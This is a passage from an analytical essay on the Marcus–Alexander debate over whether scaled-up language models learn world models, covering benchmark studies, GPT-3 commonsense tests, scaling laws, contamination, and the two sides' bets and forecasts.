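Only one of the study's experiments used language models trained on ordinary text. In seating puzzles with three people, GPT-4 found the right arrangement every time when the clues allowed only one. The study also tested whether models would accept the same further statements after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, GPT-4 got 0.21, and the best of the eight models got 0.53. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Their low scores resemble what Marcus had noticed in GPT-2,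 which could give a right answer without a stable grasp of the situation.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can use what it has learned for a new task. They illustrated the question by contrasting Kepler, who could predict where planets would go, with Newton, whose laws explained the orbits and applied to much else.

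They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which anyone who knew Newton's laws could calculate. It did poorly. They used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions for each of five sets of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. When they used the same method on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

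The test is somewhat harsh. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the original training did little to make the network represent it. That can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also left out the planet's distance from the sun, which the network could have computed from its input.

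Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They assigned each board position a random label, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. The earlier training did not help the transformer on this test, although it did help the four other kinds of network they tried.

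The researchers thought this happened because the network had kept only enough of the board to predict the next move. When they trained it to draw the board, it often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The calculation about the trophies predicts this, since training gives no direct reward for details that don't change the next word.

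This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who showed that Othello-GPT uses its internal board for the task it was trained on. But a world model should also be usable for other tasks, and here the evidence favours Marcus. He can also point to a study by Lemos and others, described by Vafa and colleagues. In that study, a graph network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built in his laws of motion. This comparison, which Marcus didn't have in 2020, suggests that built-in structure can help where prediction alone failed, though in this case those laws were a large part of the answer.

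### Situations that exist only in the prompt

Marcus's prompts described situations that no training text could have contained, such as where one person's clothes were. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) is closer to this than the games are. It tested models on prompts in which words had meanings specific to that prompt. The models formed internal representations of these meanings, but the representations were "largely inert". Models whose parameters are public struggled to use them, both to predict the next token and in tasks that required a model of the new situation. The most advanced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, succeeded only some of the time.

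In September 2026, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* argued that a few worked examples can get models to use such representations. If so, the representations aren't entirely inert, and the earlier prompts may have failed to bring out an ability the models had. Marcus could still reasonably call the ability unreliable, since a person needs no worked examples to remember where the clothes are.

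*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes a similar middle position. Predicting the next token may implicitly teach a model about actions and their effects if the data is diverse enough, but ordinary language training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions over long interactions or when somebody intervenes in an unfamiliar way. The taxi networks, for example, couldn't cope with detours.

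Marcus has held to his view. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), he wrote that language models try to manage without anything like traditional, explicit world models. He found it astonishing how far they get, but blamed this design choice for much of what goes wrong with them. He considers the lack of world models as important as their failures in reasoning. In a December 2025 Marketplace interview, *large language models versus world models*, he explained why he thinks world models are key to general intelligence. By then LeCun, Google and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li were working on such systems in different ways.

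A conventional chess program keeps the board in a table that its programmers designed and that every part of the program can consult. Marcus is right that a network trained only to predict text has no such explicit model built in, but it is harder to say whether this explains the mistakes. The two larger taxi networks had the same architecture and no explicit map, but when detours replaced 1% of their turns, one failed on nearly half its journeys and the other on about 1%. They had been trained on different routes, and on different numbers of them.

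## Whether GPT-2's failures predict those of larger models

Marcus's conclusion in January 2020 depended on GPT-2 being a fair test of its method. He wrote that empiricism had been given "every advantage in the world" and had still failed. In June 2022 Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that GPT-2 was far too small for its mistakes to show much about what a larger model would do.

### A brain with 100 trillion parameters

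Alexander put GPT-2 at about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 at about 100 billion. He gave two answers for the human brain. The responsible one is that brains and neural networks don't correspond closely enough for anyone to calculate a number. The "irresponsible answer" is 100 trillion, roughly the usual estimate of the number of connections between a brain's cells.

Alexander's "irresponsible answer" was that GPT-2, 100,000 times smaller than a brain, could reason a little, and GPT-3, 1,000 times smaller than a brain, could reason noticeably better. He couldn't see how anyone could look at that progression and conclude that no model of this kind would ever match a brain.

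The comparison is as shaky as he admits, and it leaves out the training text. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text held nearly 7 billion words, which would take a person 80 years to read at about 240,000 words a day. Marcus's claim that GPT-2 had "every advantage" is therefore right about its training text, but wrong about its number of parameters if the brain is the standard.

Alexander also argued from evolution that the roughly 5 million years separating chimpanzees from people were long enough to enlarge a brain but too short to invent a fundamentally new design. If so, enlarging the existing design produced abilities that no chimpanzee has. But a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the brain being enlarged already had structure that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A nativist can say that GPT-2 lacked this structure.

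In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had made him sound as if he claimed proof, when he had called the failures of large systems evidence that researchers ought to consider alternatives. Alexander mentioned the complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*. The post Marcus quoted now has "provide evidence" where his quotation had "prove".

How strong is the evidence, then? Suppose someone is undecided, at 50%, about whether enlarging such programs could ever produce general intelligence. If it can't, GPT-2 was certain to fail some of Marcus's prompts. If it can, but possibly only at a much larger size, GPT-2 still had perhaps a 90% chance of failing them. After seeing the failures, the probability that enlargement can't work is

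0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

The failures raise this person's estimate from 50% to 53%. They would raise it more for someone who had expected a network of GPT-2's size to succeed. GPT-3's improvement is also weak evidence, because Marcus too expected a bigger program to get more answers right.

### A defect of kind

Marcus thought the size of the program was irrelevant. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he wrote that GPT-3 was an improvement on GPT-2 but showed "zero qualitative change". In his view, the newer programs had a larger record of how people string words together but still no model of the world. He expected GPT-4 to make fewer glaring mistakes, and thought it might take three paragraphs instead of one to trip it up.

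The two positions are hard to tell apart because both predict that each new program will make fewer mistakes. If the defect lies in the kind of program rather than its size, larger programs should do no better than smaller ones on some types of question. Marcus thought he had found such questions in BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models that 442 researchers published in June 2022. Scores rose with size on many of the tests but not on others. Marcus quoted the paper's conclusion that progress "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone".

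Scores that stay flat as models grow are better evidence for Marcus than any list of mistakes, because they suggest that the next model will fail too, but they can still mislead. In October 2022 Suzgun and colleagues took 23 BIG-bench tasks on which language models had not beaten the average human rater, and gave the models examples of answers with the reasoning written out. A relative of GPT-3 trained on computer code then beat the average rater on 17 of the 23. The earlier scores on those 17 tasks had understated what the models could do.

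Pinker, who sympathizes with the nativists, was less sure than Marcus that later models would keep making such blunders. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples ...*, he admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. He answered "Perhaps" to the question of whether each new GPT would avoid the mistakes Marcus and Davis had found in the last one. But he denied that this was a path toward omniscience, for much the same reasons he had given Seabrook.

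### From 20% to 100%

Alexander then imagined an ideal benchmark containing every reasoning problem one might put to a person. If GPT-2 got 20% right and GPT-3 got 40%, he asked, why shouldn't some later GPT get 100%?

These scores are invented, and many curves pass through both. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and in Alexander's comparison the human brain has 1,000 times as many as GPT-3. The table extrapolates from the two scores under three assumptions.

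| What each hundredfold increase in size does | Score of a brain-sized network | Size needed for 99%, compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 points | 70% | About 800,000 times larger |
| Removes a quarter of the remaining errors | 61% | More than 10²⁸ times larger |
| Closes two-thirds of the gap to a ceiling of 50% | 48% | No size is enough |

Alexander asked only whether a future GPT might reach 100%, and he is right that Marcus couldn't rule it out. But even the most favourable of these curves puts a brain-sized network well below 100%, so anyone who expects more needs a reason to think that progress will speed up.

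A single percentage also doesn't show which questions a program gets right. A program's score could double because it went from half marks to full marks on grammar-like puzzles, while it still got every question about the location of objects wrong. Alexander challenged Marcus to name a kind of reasoning problem that GPTs would never solve, which is a better question than how the total score will change.

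### What the scaling law measures

By 2022 Alexander had better evidence of steady progress than two invented scores. In January 2020, the month of Marcus's essay, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many transformers, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the average penalty on the next token fell along a smooth curve as the networks grew. With enough text and training, a network with N parameters had a penalty of about

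L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

The small exponent means that progress is steady but expensive. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies L by 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95, a reduction of 5%. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion multiplies it by

(175 / 1.5)^(−0.076) ≈ 0.70,

so the law implies an error about 30% lower. In absolute terms, L falls from about 2.30 to 1.60. Since L is an average of logarithms, the typical probability that the network gives to the correct token rises from e^(−2.30) ≈ 0.10 to e^(−1.60) ≈ 0.20. (OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different mixture of text, so these are the law's figures and not measurements of the two programs.)

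In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern showed that GPT-3 had stayed on the predicted curve well beyond the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested. This surprised him because other large models had made him think the curves were starting to bend. The formula must eventually fail, since it predicts that loss will fall below the entropy of text, but in 2020 there was no sign of this happening.

The law describes the average penalty, which is a poor guide to any one ability. The drop from 2.30 to 1.60 is about 1 bit per token. In the earlier calculation about Marcus's trophies, learning to keep track of objects saved about 0.0002 bits per word. That is roughly one five-thousandth of the improvement, so the curve would look the same whether or not the network had learned to track objects.

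Abilities can also appear abruptly while the penalty for wrong predictions falls smoothly. Suppose a network has to get ten steps right to solve a problem. If it has a 50% chance of getting each step right, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90%, it succeeds about one time in three. Someone who counted only solved problems would see almost no progress for a long time, then what looked like a sudden new ability.

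Gwern suggested a mechanism for such jumps. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so at first memorising is easier. With enough varied text, there are too many sums to memorise, and learning the procedure becomes the easier way to reduce prediction errors. This explanation is plausible, but it gives no way to tell when an ability will appear, and Gwern himself asked how anyone could predict "what emerges when".

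*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3's larger size greatly improved performance across many tasks when a prompt contained only a few examples, sometimes to the level of systems trained for the task. Gwern, who was enthusiastic about GPT-3, found that it failed to learn parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. However many examples he added, its probabilities for the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50. Because he looked at the probabilities themselves, unlucky sampling can't explain this result. He also thought that GPT-3 still struggled with common sense.

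### Running Marcus's prompts again

In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supported his forecast by taking nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's essay and giving them word for word to a newer version of GPT-3.

The larger model got five of the nine answers clearly right: there were three trophies and four cookies, drinking hydrochloric acid would probably kill you, and people from Mykonos and Hamburg spoke Greek and German. In the two it got wrong, keys left in a pub turned up "in my purse", and a broken bottle that had lost all its water still contained a third of a litre. Alexander was undecided about the other two, in which an anvil made a foot bleed and someone from Trenton spoke fluent Spanish, so he put the score at between five and seven.

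He thought that most of the remaining errors came from the wording of the prompts. When he asked where someone's keys would be if they left them on a table in a bar and went home, GPT-3 correctly answered that the keys would be on the table. Marcus and Davis had already replied to this defence in 2020. They had found a long-winded version of one of their own prompts that GPT-3 answered correctly, but objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. A user who doesn't already know where the keys are can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

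Alexander's result was probably not luck. GPT-2 had scored about 20% on Marcus's pilot benchmark, and a program with a 20% chance of getting each of nine prompts right would get five or more right only about one time in fifty. The newer program was better at this sort of question, as Marcus acknowledged.

### The 157 tests of August 2020

Marcus and Davis had meanwhile written new prompts for GPT-3. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. In their August 2020 article, Marcus and Davis listed six failures. In one, the prompt described somebody with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer whose suit is stained go to court in a bathing suit, where the bailiff shows him in.

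The article linked to the full results, which look less one-sided. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) listed 157 tests and marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the tests as a benchmark.

They had good reason to. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt the game answered sensibly, and kept no record of how many they dropped. If the game and the ordinary GPT-3 had behaved identically, all the remaining tests would have been failures. Instead 45% were successes, so the game was an unreliable stand-in for GPT-3.

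Gwern attributed the difference partly to the game's developers having trained its model further on adventure stories, and to players being unable to control the settings. He also reported that the game's first reply to a custom prompt always came from GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. If that was already so in August 2020, some prompts on the list may have been ones that GPT-2 failed and GPT-3 then got right.

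Marcus and Davis sometimes graded GPT-3 severely. In one test, the prompt described a diner without a spoon who tries to drink cold soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had him ask his neighbour to share a spoon. They marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt's scenario was already unrealistic.

Most of the prompts appear twice in the record because Summers-Stay ran them at two "temperatures", 0 and 0.7. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it samples more freely. The list opens with 22 prompts about biology and physical objects, not counting a pair that Marcus and Davis repeated because of a typing error. By Marcus and Davis's own marking, GPT-3 succeeded on 14 of the 22 at temperature 0 and on 2 of 21 at 0.7.

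So the complaint about sampling, which was speculative for GPT-2, has good support for GPT-3. Readers of the article couldn't have known this. Its story about lemonade stirred with a cigarette, which digresses to the Cremation Association of North America, was generated at the higher temperature. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. But in the cranberry juice story, the drinker died at temperature 0, so better settings wouldn't have removed every absurd mistake.

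### The score in 2022

Alexander also reran the article's six failed prompts on the newer GPT-3. He gave it full marks for four, half a mark for the one about the lawyer, who now explained himself to the court, and nothing for the story about buying a friend a top, for a total of 4.5 out of 6.

Davis objected that Alexander had tested only prompts the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose the program hadn't changed, and each run of each prompt had the same 45% chance of success as in 2020. Six prompts chosen because they had failed once would then produce four or more successes about a quarter of the time. This overstates the effect of luck, because some prompts are harder than others and would fail again, but four out of six is weak evidence either way.

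Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran almost the whole list on the version then public. The table shows their results beside Alexander's.

| Test | Program | How the testers chose the prompts | Right | Doubtful | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, 157 runs | Original GPT-3 | Designed to be hard, and AI Dungeon had failed them | 71 (45%) | 16 | 70 |
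| June 2022, 9 prompts | Newer GPT-3 | GPT-2 had failed them | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| June 2022, 6 prompts | Newer GPT-3 | The original GPT-3 had failed them | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| June 2022, 80 prompts | Newer GPT-3 | Nearly all of the 2020 list | 40 (50%) | 8 | 32 |

An increase from 45% to 50% is small, and Davis and Marcus found examples where GPT-3 had got worse. In 2020 it answered correctly that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven. In 2022 it answered five. They also noticed that the new version was much less likely to say something bizarre or wander off the subject.

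But the two totals aren't comparable, because the 2020 figure combines both temperatures, whereas Davis and Marcus used only 0.7 in 2022. At that temperature, the newer program succeeded on 8 of the 22 opening prompts, compared with 2 of 21 in 2020. The combined total hides this considerable improvement. However, 8 is still fewer than the 14 that the older program managed at temperature 0, so some of the gain may have come from the newer program more often sampling answers that the older one already ranked first. Twenty-two prompts are too few to settle this, and some other settings also differed.

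Neither of these comparisons with the original GPT-3 is a good test of the effect of size. Alexander described the newer version as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on instructions and on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI hadn't announced any increase in parameters. The title of Alexander's post credits size with fixing the flubs. Size is the obvious candidate for explaining the change from GPT-2 to the original GPT-3, but not the change from the original GPT-3 to InstructGPT.

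### How easily a tester can find new failures

Marcus's main reply was that the particular prompts didn't matter. He wrote that the general phenomenon was what had to be replicable, and he and Davis could still find new failures in every category they had tested. Researchers had just discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on several benchmarks. Davis got this technique to fail on his first try by asking when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

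Davis published more of these in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), where he called the results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 gave the right answer, and some experiments with Winograd schemas, where he had been confident it would do well.

Marcus is right that fixing old examples doesn't show that a program has stopped making that kind of mistake, but his own standard is almost impossible to meet. A tester who tries 300 prompts in a day has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure even if the program is wrong only 1% of the time. At the 40% failure rate of June 2022, the first few prompts would probably be enough. Both programs could be called "still easy to break", although one fails forty times as often as the other. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander,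 who expected the same, declined.

To measure progress fairly, someone would have to settle on a procedure for writing prompts before seeing the program, then report how many prompts the program failed. Marcus and Davis could not easily do this while OpenAI denied them access. They had about 150 runs of GPT-3 through someone else's account, and the public couldn't use it freely until November 2021. Marcus compared their work to a game of twenty questions, which could produce a good hunch but no firm result about any one example.

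### Prompts that a program may already have read

A published prompt can also stop being a good test if later models are trained on it. By June 2022 Marcus's essay had been on the web for more than two years. OpenAI kept its training data secret, and Marcus pointed out that the data might have included his examples.

To check whether OpenAI had added the answers by hand, Alexander tried a similar example alongside each prompt, and he concluded that it hadn't. He didn't publish these extra examples, but the check is the right one, since a memorised answer about trophies wouldn't help with a question about, say, umbrellas.

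Copying from Marcus's essay would have given GPT-3 the wrong answers, because the essay prints GPT-2's mistakes straight after the prompts. A program that had memorised the page would continue with "five trophies". The August 2020 article, in which Marcus and Davis explained that a table too wide for a doorway should go through on its side or with its legs off, is a more likely source of help. In June 2022 the newer GPT-3 suggested removing the legs in Alexander's test and turning the table sideways in Davis and Marcus's test, but both solutions are obvious enough that it may not have needed the article.

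Contamination became a much bigger worry once companies were advertising scores on public benchmarks. One remedy is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both, so memorization wasn't the main reason for their high scores.

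### Changing the names, the numbers and the kiwis

Another remedy is to alter existing questions. *GSM-Symbolic*, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in October 2024, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Someone who understands a problem about apples can solve it for any number of apples, and Marcus had called for this ability in *The Algebraic Mind*.

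Most models did worse on the altered versions, and their scores varied from one set of numbers to another, though the strongest models' scores hardly changed. Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that much of the decline could be due to chance, and that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder whether or not a program understands the question.

The Apple researchers also added remarks that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, which lowered scores far more than their other alteration. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. One small model's score fell by about 66 percentage points on problems of this type. The score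 of OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, fell from about 95% to 77%.

This is close to what Marcus had been describing since GPT-2. A program that pictured the kiwis would know that small ones still count. One reply, found in Gwern's 2020 advice on writing prompts, is that details in human writing are normally there for a reason, so a program that learned from such writing will try to use them. People do this too. When French researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked the captain's age, most calculated an answer from those numbers. The reply makes the mistake easier to understand, but a user who mentions small kiwis still gets the wrong total.

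The pattern across models favours Alexander more than the average does. The irrelevant remark tended to hurt weaker models more, and a defect that shrinks as programs improve looks like a matter of degree. But o1-preview still lost nearly a fifth of its marks when the remark was added to problems for ten-year-olds.

In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, tested reasoning models on simple puzzles made harder by lengthening them. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved short versions but failed completely beyond a certain length, even when the researchers gave them the method. Marcus publicised the result as a possible knockout blow.

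Alex Lawsen replied the same month that some of the longer solutions exceeded the models' output limits. In a preliminary test, models did well when he asked them to write a program that generates the moves instead of listing the moves themselves. He also noticed that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them.

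Rare errors also add up. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, and a player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only about a 36% chance of finishing without a mistake. Marcus replied that ordinary computer programs have solved the puzzle for decades, and that a general intelligence shouldn't do worse.

Output limits can't explain a less famous result from the same study. One model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within the first five moves of a river-crossing puzzle that has a much shorter solution. The researchers suspected that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training. If so, its skill depended on how familiar the puzzle was, much as GPT-2's knowledge of a city's language had depended on how often people write about the city.

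All of these models are now old, and their scores don't show what the systems of late 2026 can do with kiwis or discs. The most recent tests of this general kind are the two 2026 studies of words defined in the prompt. The models could not have memorised those meanings, and they often failed to use them without worked examples.

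## What each side would accept as decisive

Marcus and Alexander both tried to turn their views into predictions with dates, odds and sometimes money. On several of these, however, they expected the same result, so the outcome could not help decide between them.

### The bet on GPT-4

In his June 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus proposed a bet on GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He predicted that with unrestricted access, he and Davis would need only a day to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He assumed GPT-4 would have basically the same architecture as GPT-3, with more data. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find many problems.

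To use invented numbers, suppose Marcus put the chance of finding failures at 99% and Alexander put it at 97%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two views and then saw the failures would raise their confidence in Marcus's view to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) ≈ 0.505,

or from 50% to 50.5%. A day without failures would have been much more informative, and would have cut it to 25%, but neither man expected one.

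The terms were also loose. Marcus didn't specify how many failures would count as "lots", or how many prompts he and Davis could try. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the architecture secret, so outsiders couldn't have checked his assumption about it. The two men would have been more likely to take opposite sides of a bet on GPT-4's error rate on questions written in advance. But Marcus, too, expected each new model to make fewer errors, so they would have had to find an error rate they disagreed about.

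Alexander accepted that fixing mistakes doesn't settle the matter either. In the Astral Codex Ten post where he reran Marcus's old prompts, he imagined that people were still using the chatbot ELIZA. If a user types "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, ELIZA answers "Hello" and starts over. Its developers could fix this within a year, and the improved ELIZA still wouldn't be intelligent. Alexander therefore claimed only that Marcus's examples hadn't identified whatever ability GPT lacked.

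Marcus's view could still be right after any particular mistake is fixed, and a new mistake doesn't refute Alexander's view as long as a later model fixes it.

### Five forecasts

Alexander ended his reply with five forecasts he was willing to defend. He set a deadline of 2030 for two of them and none for the others.

| Forecast | Probability | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Almost certainly correct |
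| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps beats a ten-year-old | 66% | Open |
| The first system that most people agree is generally intelligent descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open, because people don't agree that any system qualifies |
| It also involves no paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Open |
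| It involves no further paradigm shift at all, beyond necessities such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% | Open |

Marcus has made the admission that Alexander's 97% forecast requires. In *How to Rethink A.I.*, a 2025 essay in The New York Times, he wrote that earlier generations of GPT models had been impressive advances on their predecessors, though he thought progress had since slowed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also called the model, which OpenAI released that September, "pretty impressive". But he had already expected GPT-4 to improve on GPT-3, so we learn little more from Alexander's success here than we would have from the GPT-4 bet.

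The forecast about embarrassing errors contains two standards, and a program could meet one without meeting the other. It might outscore nearly every ten-year-old and still occasionally make a mistake that no child would make. In August 2025 Marcus reported that GPT-5 had trouble following the rules of chess, but OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and the forecast has more than three years left.

Each of the three forecasts about general intelligence adds a condition to the one above it in the table, so subtraction shows how Alexander divided up the possibilities:

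- 40% for deep learning with only minor additions
- 26% for deep learning with some other paradigm shift
- 24% for deep learning with neurosymbolic systems that people deliberately added
- 10% for something that doesn't descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning

Alexander therefore gave at most a 40% chance to the strong conclusion, that a large enough text predictor would need no further invention. He gave nearly 25% to roughly the hybrid that Marcus favours, so their views were closer than the tone of their posts suggests.

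Even the 40% depends partly on how Alexander defined "no further paradigm shifts". He meant that the system wouldn't differ from the AIs of 2022 much more than those differed from the AIs of 2015. The transformer dates from 2017, so his forecast apparently leaves room for another invention as important.

### Marcus's wagers

Marcus's best-known wagers were with other people. In May 2022 Elon Musk predicted general intelligence by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus put up $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and others joined. By June the stake had reached $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*).

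In an article for Duke Corporate Education, Wadhwa describes the bet offered to Musk as even money, with Musk winning if AI could master three of five tests by 2029. The Next Web (2022) reported that Marcus had ordered the tests from those most people find easiest to those that require expertise. The easiest was to watch a film and explain accurately what is going on. Musk hadn't accepted when Wadhwa wrote, and he isn't known to have accepted since.

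Musk later predicted that AI would soon be smarter than any individual person. Marcus replied with another open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*. There is no sign that Musk took this bet either, and the deadline passed without general agreement that such a system existed.

Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, they listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that Brundage would win if AI systems could do eight of them by the end of 2027.

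| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

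The loser donates to a charity the winner chooses, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. Brundage therefore needs a 20/22 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even. Marcus needs only about 9%, so by accepting the bet he revealed very little about his own confidence. The two men make the same point in a note they added to the terms.

Only seven of the tasks are below the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so eight successes would have to include at least one at that level. Marcus could therefore win even if an AI did everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts are expected to do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) similarly objected that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of general intelligence. A loss for Marcus would be more decisive, since both men agreed beforehand that eight successes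 would be strong evidence of generality.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Judges will make the final decision based on what is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so a task could count as done even if no company had done it.

The choice of threshold greatly affects which side is expected to win. In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The same page showed a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which is close to the condition under which Musk would have won.

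None of these wagers depends on how the system works. A network trained only on text would count the same as a neurosymbolic hybrid, so Marcus could lose every wager and still be right about the route to general intelligence.

### The bet on pictures

Alexander has won a bet about whether a particular weakness would last, though his opponent was a reader called Vitor and the subject was image generation. In June 2022 DALL-E 2 often drew everything a prompt mentioned but combined the parts wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Vitor thought this showed that the program lacked an internal world model. The two then bet $100, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (July 2025).

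The two men agreed on five prompts. One described a stained-glass picture of a library, in which a raven with a key in its mouth perches on a woman's shoulder. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced an image that was right in every detail.

Alexander claimed victory after only three months, based on images from Google's Imagen, but professional data labellers judged that those images matched one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they judged that DALL-E 3's images matched two. In June 2025 GPT-4o's images matched all five, and Gwern, whom the two men had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

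The terms were generous to Alexander. A model that drew each prompt correctly one time in ten would have a 65% chance of getting a given prompt right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. Winning was therefore weak evidence that a model was reliable. Alexander's report that GPT-4o produced all five pictures on the first try is better evidence.

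In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He called it a "stupid bet" because developers can train a model on any prompt that is already public. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked for a scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. But he also tried a new prompt of the easier kind, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and GPT-4o drew it correctly, which memorising five published prompts wouldn't explain.

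Alexander had himself published an example of a program failing to follow a long instruction, which involved a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He compared the program to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He still thought that programs progress from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that people call it "real understanding" once the patterns are as deep as those that people can match. He thought fixing this failure might require skills such as planning, which could emerge from training or which developers might add by hand. In that last case, Marcus can reasonably say that matching deeper patterns wasn't enough.

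Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Like the GPT-4 bet, it needs a rule about how many attempts a tester may make, because a single success can be as uninformative as a single failure. In June 2025 Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Imagen 4 had failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, a test he had been using since 2022. Ten months later the software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican. The picture proves that a model can now draw this, but not how often it succeeds.

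### What correct answers would leave open

Pinker thought that even if a language model stopped making the kind of mistake Marcus pointed out, that would not show that people use language the way GPT does or that general intelligence was near.
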